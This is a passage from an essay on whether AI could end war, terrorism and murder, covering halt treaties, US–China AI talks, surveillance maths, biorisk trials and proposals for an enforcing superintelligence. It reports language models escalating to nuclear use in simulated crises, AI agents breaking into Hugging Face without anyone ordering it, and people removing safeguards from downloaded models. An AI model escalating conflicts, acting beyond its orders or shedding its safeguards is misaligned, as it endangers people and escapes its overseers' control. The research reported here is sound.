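These limits are strict enough to rule out training an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though existing models would stay in use. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips running at half their top speed would take roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, and use interviews and whistleblower protections to catch violations.

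Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some risk of authoritarian misuse. They also admit that the political will doesn't yet exist. They want both the United States and China in the agreement because a Chinese company might catch up within only about six months if the United States paused alone, whereas if both countries paused, it might take perhaps a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

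In the bargaining model, a halt works by keeping *p*₂ close to *p*₁, but it would be difficult to make it last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and then counting chips would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their plan. In response, they point out that it restricts research and lets the coalition lower its thresholds, and they hope the time gained can be used to learn how to align a superintelligence. The restrictions on research look like the weakest part, because it is much harder to check what a few dozen researchers are thinking about than to count chips. If sanctions fail, the draft treaty also allows the coalition to disrupt a forbidden project. Sabotage would therefore remain a last resort, with clearer rules than MAIM has about when to use it.

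Elias Carayannis and John Draper worry that a superintelligence built in a world where war is normal will fight either for the state that owns it or for itself. In a paper first published in 2022, they propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty, in which states would end their existing wars and renounce future ones before such a machine exists. Governments would then have reasons to follow a widely accepted rule against war, and the machine might too.

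One objection is that states have already made this promise. They renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, eleven years before the Second World War, and the UN Charter forbids aggression. A peace treaty can't solve a commitment problem merely by adding another promise that states could break. The lawyers Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defend such treaties in *The Internationalists* (2017), arguing that outlawing war made conquest much rarer after 1945 because other states stopped recognising the conqueror's gains. But refusing recognition deters conquest only if those states are strong enough for their disapproval to matter, and the owner of a superintelligence might not need anybody's recognition.

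Rendall and colleagues use the "triple risk" in their title to mean three dangers for a country that races to build superintelligence: it could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They don't think China is clearly racing, and they want the United States to work on AI safety, both alone and with China, without provoking a race. This asks for less than a halt or a peace treaty. Joint research could succeed even if arms control fails, because it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it.

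Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against this kind of restraint in 2024. He argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could give up some of it to work on safety when the dangerous moment came. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that an American government would actually use its lead for safety. The bargaining model gives reason to doubt the first assumption. Aschenbrenner's argument still has some force, because a country that had given up its lead would have less time to be careful if China did start to race.

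### When language models play the leaders

A race could also make wars more likely by giving AI a role in the decisions that lead to them. Software shortens the time for making decisions, and officials under pressure may rely on its advice. Several teams have tested how language models behave as leaders in simulated crises.

In the 2024 war games by Rivera and colleagues, all five models escalated, though the results are now mainly of historical interest. Each model, GPT-4 and Claude 2 among them, ran eight countries for fourteen turns. The countries tended to build up arms against one another even when the game began in a neutral world, with no invasion or cyberattack. Nuclear attacks were rare, and a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm launched the most.

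*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and the models simulated such teams. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models were more aggressive in some versions and more sensitive to changes in the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference.

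In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced a move and then chose its actual move, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, and threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

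GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but it won three quarters of the games with a fixed last turn, sometimes by escalating sharply near the end. This resembles the logic of preventive war, in which believing that time is running out makes attacking look better than waiting.

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. The 95% figure partly reflects the game's design, which started players in a crisis and listed nuclear weapons among their options. Twenty-one games are also too few to give exact rates. No simulation can reproduce the fear of dying in a real nuclear war, which may be the main thing that has held leaders back. Because the crisis was simulated, the models may have treated it as a game. Companies have also released more capable models since.

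The experiments undermine the idea that an AI adviser will automatically be calmer than a general. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find a way out of a crisis that neither people nor today's models can see. But governments will probably have to get through part of the race with help from systems more like the ones Payne tested.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about these dangers. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official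 accounts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, and the talks aren't specifically about machines that far exceed people.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the channel might carry a warning when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country without anyone having ordered it to. This is no longer hypothetical, since agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If the target had been a Chinese power station, then without a warning Beijing would have had to guess whether the attack was deliberate. Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree which are serious enough to pass on.

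In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This goes further than the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting includes the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In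 its own account, China refers to keeping AI under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has said what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

The two armed forces have been talking too. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes two days of meetings on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and talks in Shanghai later that month about unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Progress toward an agreement on preventing accidents was slow. Also in November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way talks and issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction.

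None of this has slowed the competition. Three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump told the summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

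Chinese experts don't seem keen on a halt either. On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published essays calling for more caution in developing AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, leading Chinese specialists rejected a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came before everything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. But the experts favoured cooperation with the United States on safety, and one proposed compulsory incident reporting, as in aviation.

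So the two governments are closer to the joint safety work that Rendall and colleagues recommend than to MIRI's treaty. The incident channel could prevent a war that begins with an accident or a false alarm. It does not address preventive war, in which B understands what A is doing and attacks to stop it. To prevent that, the two governments would need to limit the most advanced projects and verify those limits, and neither has publicly offered to do either. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow.

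### Would the danger rise before it fell?

In Fearon's model, B's reason to attack is strongest just before A succeeds and disappears once A is too strong to fight. The years just before a friendly superintelligence is built could therefore be the most dangerous since 1945, even if it could then bring a lasting peace.

The earlier toy model, with a war on the scale of the Second World War once a century on average, gives a rough estimate of the added risk. If the race tripled the yearly risk for ten years, the chance of at least one such war in that decade would rise from about 10% to about 26%, and the expected number of wars would rise by 0.2. A perfect peace afterwards would prevent one expected war per century, so it would have to last twenty years to offset that increase. Someone who was sure of the peace might accept that. But this reasoning works only if the world could recover from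 the war and the machine would be friendly. A nuclear war might kill a large part of humanity, and a machine built in a hurry to beat a rival is less likely to be safe.

The dangerous period isn't inevitable. If AI improved slowly, or if spying kept the two countries nearly level, neither would face a sudden loss of power. AI short of superintelligence might help by monitoring arms agreements and perhaps, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, by allowing states to make promises they can't break. B might also not realise what A had built until it was too late to attack, though a single intelligence report could end that peace.

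On present evidence, a fast race between two nuclear powers with no verified limits would probably make the world more dangerous for some years before any friendly superintelligence could make it safer. Slower progress or a verified agreement could avoid much of that danger. An agreement would be easiest to reach while both governments still think superintelligence is far off, but they would also have the least reason to make concessions then.

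## Could AI stop terrorism and murder?

Governments can prevent a war by agreement, but a single person can decide to commit a murder or a terrorist attack. Most terrorism is part of a wider war, and the armed groups behind it are usually well known, so better detection would help more against murder and against secret plots in otherwise peaceful countries.

### Motive, means and opportunity

An attacker needs a motive, the means and an opportunity. Removing any one of them prevents the attack, and AI could help remove all three.

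Motives can change. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 Americans talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered their evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, a large drop for one conversation, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants were paid volunteers, and someone planning to kill has good reason not to discuss it with a machine that might report him.

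Governments already restrict the means of killing, such as explosives, poisons and, in most countries, guns. AI could check buyers more reliably and notice suspicious purchases. This works best for rare, specialised goods and does little about knives and cars, which nobody can take out of circulation.

AI could give attackers fewer chances to kill by recognising a drawn gun on camera and locking a school's doors sooner. It could also help police solve more murders, which would deter some people from committing them, though not attackers who expect to die. When Denmark added many more offenders to its DNA database, registration cut reoffending in the following year by up to 42%, apparently because offenders expected the police to catch them (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021).

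### One plotter among 800,000 people

Suppose 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and an AI system that monitors everyone catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. That is probably far better than any real system could do, but it would still raise about 8 million false alarms and 9,900 true ones, so only about one alarm in 800 would be correct.

If a share *p* of people are plotting, and the system catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the share of alarms that are right is

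*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half its alarms to be right, the system could flag no more than 9,900 innocent people, or about one in 808,000.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 11% |
| 0.00012% | 9,900 | 50% |

A second, equally accurate test would be enough if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. It would leave 9,801 true alarms and about 8,000 false ones. But a crime novelist whose web searches look suspicious will also have suspicious library loans. If the second test wrongly flags a tenth of the innocent people the first one flagged, 800,000 false alarms remain.

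More intelligence can lower the error rate only if plotters behave differently from other people in ways that someone can observe. Many do. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in 64% of cases the offender had told family or friends about his intentions. Tips help because they narrow the search to a smaller group in which plotters are more common. Suppose people report 100,000 acquaintances, of whom 1,000 are plotting. The same detector now raises 990 true alarms and 99 false ones, so ten out of eleven are right. But it never examines the 9,000 plotters whom nobody reported.

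AI could help security services decide whom to watch first when they have too many suspects to watch them all. In 2017, Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, was investigating about 3,000 people and had previously looked into some 20,000 others. The lawyer David Anderson reviewed four attacks from that year, and in three of them MI5 had already come across at least one attacker.

But an intention leaves no trace before it forms. Many murders begin as an argument, and an hour earlier the killer didn't know he would kill. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) asked 160 teams to predict how children's lives would turn out, using almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of some 4,200 families. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one that used four pieces of information. A system with live data would know much more than those teams did, especially in the last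 minutes before an attack, but it would have to watch everybody all the time to get that data.

### Forecasting who will be shot

Murder is easier to forecast than terrorism because it is more common and concentrates in certain places and social circles. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), trained a model on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people it rated most at risk, 13% became shooting victims within 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

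That is impressive, but it amounts to about 65 victims, and Chicago had well over 3,000 in a period of that length, so the list missed about 98% of them. A longer list would include more victims, but also more people who would never be shot.

The model predicts victims instead of offenders partly to avoid the bias in arrest records, which reflect where police choose to patrol as well as who commits crimes. Police usually learn of shootings wherever they happen. Heller and colleagues found that, on average, the predictions didn't exaggerate the risk to Black men. They recommended using the predictions to offer services, not to direct the police.

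A programme called READI Chicago offered men at high risk of violence an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and interrupt the thoughts that lead them into fights. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) reported a randomised trial with 2,456 men referred by an algorithm, outreach workers or prison staff. After 20 months there was no significant change in the main measure, an index of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and murders fell by 65%, but this could have been chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Among the men referred by outreach workers, these arrests fell by 79% and the number of times the men were shot or killed fell by 43%. The researchers had planned to analyse this group separately, which makes the result more credible, but it still needs to be replicated. It also suggests that people who know the neighbourhood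 notice things that police records leave out, such as who is ready to change.

A similar approach worked in Liberia, where Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan assigned 999 men, many of them involved in crime, to receive therapy, $200 in cash, both or neither. Ten years later, the men who had received both were still committing less crime and violence than those who had received neither. AI might make such therapy cheaper, though no trial has shown that it works as well without a human counsellor.

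Giving the forecasts to police has a worse record. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated an early Chicago list of 426 people flagged by an algorithm as likely to be involved in a shooting. People on the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people who weren't on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had little guidance on how to protect anyone, and seem to have used the list to find suspects.

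Other software predicts where crimes will happen. In a Los Angeles trial by Mohler and colleagues (2015), patrols that followed an algorithm's daily map reduced crime by about 7%, but several of the researchers had a stake in the company that sold the algorithm. The news site The Markup later checked 23,631 of the same company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1% matched a reported crime. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the method on drug arrests in Oakland and found that it would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though surveys suggest similar drug use. Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no such racial difference in arrests during the Los Angeles trial, though their test couldn't detect any bias already present in ordinary patrols. Most of this research concerns burglary, car theft and drugs, so it provides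 little evidence about preventing murder.

Risk predictions also miss cases. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at low or negligible risk. Women rated low-risk greatly outnumber the others, so many of the killings will occur among them even if the ratings are fairly accurate.

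### When AI helps the attacker

AI may also give attackers means they never had before. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if an atomic bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Physicists couldn't have kept the secret for long, and some of the many people able to build the bomb would have used it.

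Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

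Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon and couldn't be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people today. Changing their minds wouldn't help much unless it worked on nearly all of them. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation is equally likely to lie anywhere between one and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent devastation only if the number needed fell between the new total and the old one, which has about a 7.5% chance. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% to 10%.

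Bostrom therefore considers surveillance of everyone. In one scenario, people wear cameras and microphones, AI interprets what they are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of world income. The system would monitor for preparations, which are easier to observe than intentions, and most false alarms would take only a few minutes of an officer's time. If each person set off one false alarm a year and each review took five minutes, about 230,000 reviewers working eight-hour days could check them all. The calculation is much less reassuring if the reviewers are wrong or corrupt, and he says almost nothing about how much freedom people would lose under such a system.

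In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill most people. Nobody knows of one, but he expects superintelligence to speed up science so much that it could find one that would otherwise have taken centuries to discover. He thinks the larger danger is the power that machines give their users, and that people overlook it when they argue about whether machines will escape control.

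Alignment may not bring safety if it means that an AI does what its user wants, because the user might belong to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. A friendly AI would refuse to help such a group. But Nielsen points out that armies and open-source developers will want systems with fewer restrictions, and that people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Building a friendly AI therefore isn't enough if somebody else can build one that obeys any user.

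In his view, the best reply is that societies have always dealt with new dangers as they appeared, using police, regulation and better technology, and that they will have superintelligence to help. He thinks this will work well in the short term but fail if capabilities improve faster than institutions can adapt.

People also disagree about whether recipes for ruin exist at all. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) suggests that physicists and chemists find them plausible because their training shows them how much power matter can hold, while economists tend not to. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, according to a summary of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). Worldwide deaths from terrorism have nearly halved in a decade of rapid technological progress, which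 so far supports his view. But one attack with an engineered disease could reverse that decline, and the absence of such an attack until now is weak evidence about new technologies.

### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Very few people have tried to kill on a huge scale. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Amodei worries that AI will supply that expertise.

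The best test of that worry is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off.

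The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and people with AI tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

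Experts had expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts, including people with a strong record in forecasting. On average, they predicted a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk.

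The laboratory trial is only weak evidence that AI wouldn't help attackers. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their job easier than a real attacker's, but they were novices at using AI. A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave them wrong advice. A lack of practical skill wasn't their only obstacle, then, and more accurate models might help more. No research team seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with newer models, although METR recommended running one every six months.

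AI helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On one difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28% and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices apparently made the models less accurate, which is reassuring only as long as a human has to be involved. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can already do some design work themselves.

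How much AI helps an attacker also depends on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), concludes that lone attackers still lack practical skill, while organised groups can combine AI's information with their members' skills and equipment. Laboratory insiders can bypass many of the safeguards. The review found no published case of researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

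Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI help with a few steps changes little when every step has to work. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.8%. But if AI raised the chance of every step to 70%, the overall chance would be 8.2%, about ten times higher.

### Can defence keep up?

An essay in Persuasion argues that any AI that could design a deadly virus could also develop a vaccine against it, or perhaps a universal vaccine, so holding back the technology could leave people less protected.

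But testing and manufacturing a vaccine may take longer than designing it. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators first authorised it that December. The company spent most of the months in between on trials and manufacturing. AI would need to shorten those steps too, and the virus would be spreading in the meantime. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection could help against many diseases, even if nobody knows in advance which one to expect.

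Companies that make synthetic DNA can also refuse dangerous orders. A US policy announced on 5 November 2026 requires researchers with federal funding to buy from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but called it incomplete, partly because it doesn't bind researchers without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls for Congress to extend the policy to those researchers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already asked for a screening law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

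Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points out that American screening rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. But even advocates don't expect complete coverage. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, define victory by 2030 as more than 80% of companies screening their orders and customers, and 90% of providers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

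Software may be the most promising area for defence, because developers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In the final of a US government competition in 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, and repaired most of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that progress on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. As a toy model, suppose that attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of the flaws in a program, independently of each other, and that defenders repair all the flaws they find. Attackers can then use a share

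*x*(1 − *x*).

If attackers and defenders search for software flaws independently, the share that only attackers find is 9% when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25% when each finds half, and 1% when each finds 99%. As AI got better at finding flaws, the world would therefore become more dangerous before it became safer. Safety would also depend on people installing the repairs, which old hospital equipment may never get. Disease is harder to defend against because nobody can update human bodies overnight.

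The balance also depends on who gets the best AI first. If defenders have it a year before attackers, they can repair software and stockpile medicines. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is one attempt to use such a lead, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A lead matters less against an attack that has no affordable defence, which is the kind Bostrom and Nielsen fear most.

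### Why one person is harder to stop than ten

Group plots are easier to detect than lone ones because members have to recruit, communicate with and trust one another. If each member independently had a 20% chance of giving the plot away, a ten-person plot would have an 89% chance of being discovered, compared with 20% for a lone plotter. Until now, lone attackers have usually had fewer skills and killed fewer people than groups. AI could weaken this trade-off between secrecy and capability by giving one person the abilities of a team.

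Detection can sharply reduce attacks long before it eliminates them. If 10,000 people a year tried to carry out an attack and AI stopped 99% of them, 100 attacks would still happen. Reducing that to one a year would mean stopping 99.99%, which is much harder because the remaining plotters would be the ones who told nobody and bought nothing unusual. If the one remaining attack each year were a stabbing, it would count as an isolated case, and terrorism would have ended by any reasonable standard. That would not be true if even one attack released an engineered plague. Whether AI could end terrorism therefore depends partly on whether recipes for ruin exist.

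Murder could be greatly reduced without new technology. Japan, which has strict gun laws, has one of the lowest murder rates in the world, about 0.2 per 100,000 people a year. If every country matched that rate, murders would fall by about 96%, but about 16,000 people would still be killed each year. Preventing most of those deaths would mean stopping people who often live with their victims, decide in minutes and use whatever is within reach.

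## Would lasting peace need one AI with the power to enforce it?

Police can't prevent every murder, but in a well-run country they are stronger than any gang, so few people need to attack a neighbour for fear of being attacked first. Governments have no police force above them, but some writers on AI think a superintelligence could become one.

### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that people without a government would fight. He considers people roughly equal, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest" by plotting or by joining with others. They quarrel for gain, safety and reputation. Even peaceful people may fight for safety, because someone who only wants to keep what he has may do best by subduing his neighbours before they can threaten him. Hobbes's remedy is a common power strong enough "to keep them all in awe".

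In the bargaining model, a power able to enforce peace solves the commitment problem. If a stronger third party had guaranteed B's share in the earlier example, B would have had no reason to attack, however strong A became.

Hobbes didn't apply this remedy to states. He compared kings to gladiators, with weapons pointed at one another and spies in each other's countries, but thought their hostility caused less misery than lawlessness among individuals because it protected their subjects' industry. That reason is weaker now that a nuclear war could destroy the industry the weapons are supposed to protect. Rousseau and Kant also doubted that a world government was the answer to war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*.

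Having a government isn't enough to prevent war. Of the 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, 57 were inside countries that already had a government. To prevent war, an enforcer has to be so strong that rebels see no hope of winning.

Some countries also stay at peace without an enforcer. Sweden and Norway last fought each other in 1814. But ending war would require every pair of countries to be that peaceful, and 195 countries make 18,915 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of going to war in any year, the world would still have a new war about every 53 years.

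### How a superintelligence might become the enforcer

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Such a machine might be almost unnoticeable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security.

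A superintelligence could become a singleton if one project gained a decisive lead and used it to stop the others from catching up. An intelligence explosion makes this more likely because it turns a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its rival. If AI's capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the leader is 13 doublings ahead, or about 8,000 times as capable. Military power might not grow in proportion, since the leader would still have to build weapons.

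Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms to states and then to international organisations. That trend is less clear than it seems, because the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

A singleton could solve problems that no single state can, such as arms races. The main danger is that it turns out to be a bad one. When a state is badly run today, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it and its neighbours can show that something better is possible. Bostrom points out that none of this would work against a bad singleton, which might also last for ever.

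### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one of the first detailed designs for such an AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argues that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that nobody can halt its progress, and that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that would stay friendly. He therefore wants an AI weaker than a superintelligence to keep order while people work on the problem of friendliness. An academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, followed in 2012.

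The plan has roughly four steps.

1. Developers build an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. Ideally they do this through an open, international and democratic process.
2. They connect it to surveillance systems worldwide and give it control of a huge number of robots, as well as links to factories, buildings and self-driving cars.
3. It helps to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and blocks any technology that threatens its work. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
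4. Within 200 years, it hands control to a more intelligent AI.

The Nanny needs so much power because its goal of abolishing involuntary death is as broad as Yudkowsky's. The protection for minorities is also weak. If a "strong majority" means two thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60% of people opposed.

Goertzel admits that the idea irritates him. Critics worry that developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replies that others would probably capture and torture those developers for the password, which gives developers a reason not to do it. His whole answer to the possibility that someone finds a fatal flaw after the launch is "Oops." He accepts that the Nanny is odious, but says the same of government, and asks for a less odious alternative that is still realistic.

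A more basic objection is that the Nanny may be no easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. According to *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that making it safe would mean solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel thinks the hard part of friendliness is keeping a system's goals stable while it rewrites itself, and the Nanny would rewrite itself very little. That removes one problem, but an error in the original goals would still affect the whole world for up to 200 years. *Narrow AI Nanny* suggests using specialised AI to run the surveillance instead, because Goertzel's machine would still be superintelligent and hard to control. People would stay in charge of the specialised AI, but they could misuse it.

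### The night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post by an AI alignment researcher, proposes a much narrower role for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The term "night-watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

The proposal assumes that countries such as the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, that the last stage will take only a year or two, and that researchers have largely solved alignment. The two countries could then sign a treaty centred on the watchman. They would first agree on a document setting out its duties, then let each other inspect its training to check that neither had hidden a way to control it.

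The AI's main duty would be to stop invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and it would watch the world closely enough to notice them coming. The researcher thinks spotting an invasion would be easy and spotting a terrorist growing a virus somewhat harder, but gives no detailed method.

Rival superintelligences would be the greatest threat to the watchman's power, so it would block training runs that might produce one, or audit the new system to make sure it wouldn't interfere. To avoid holding back AI forever, the watchman would keep improving itself and raise the limit on other AIs' capabilities. It might pay for this by earning money in the ordinary economy.

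Besides keeping the peace, the watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, prevent dictators from using AI to entrench their rule, and forbid extortion in negotiations. A panel of people, or the watchman's own simulation of one, could settle unclear cases. Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers. The rules wouldn't name those powers, because the list will change.

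One commenter argued that these extra duties would make the plan unacceptable, since most bargaining uses some kind of leverage. That seems right. An invasion is fairly easy to recognise, but deciding which threats are unfair requires moral judgement, and governments would be leaving that judgement to a machine they couldn't overrule.

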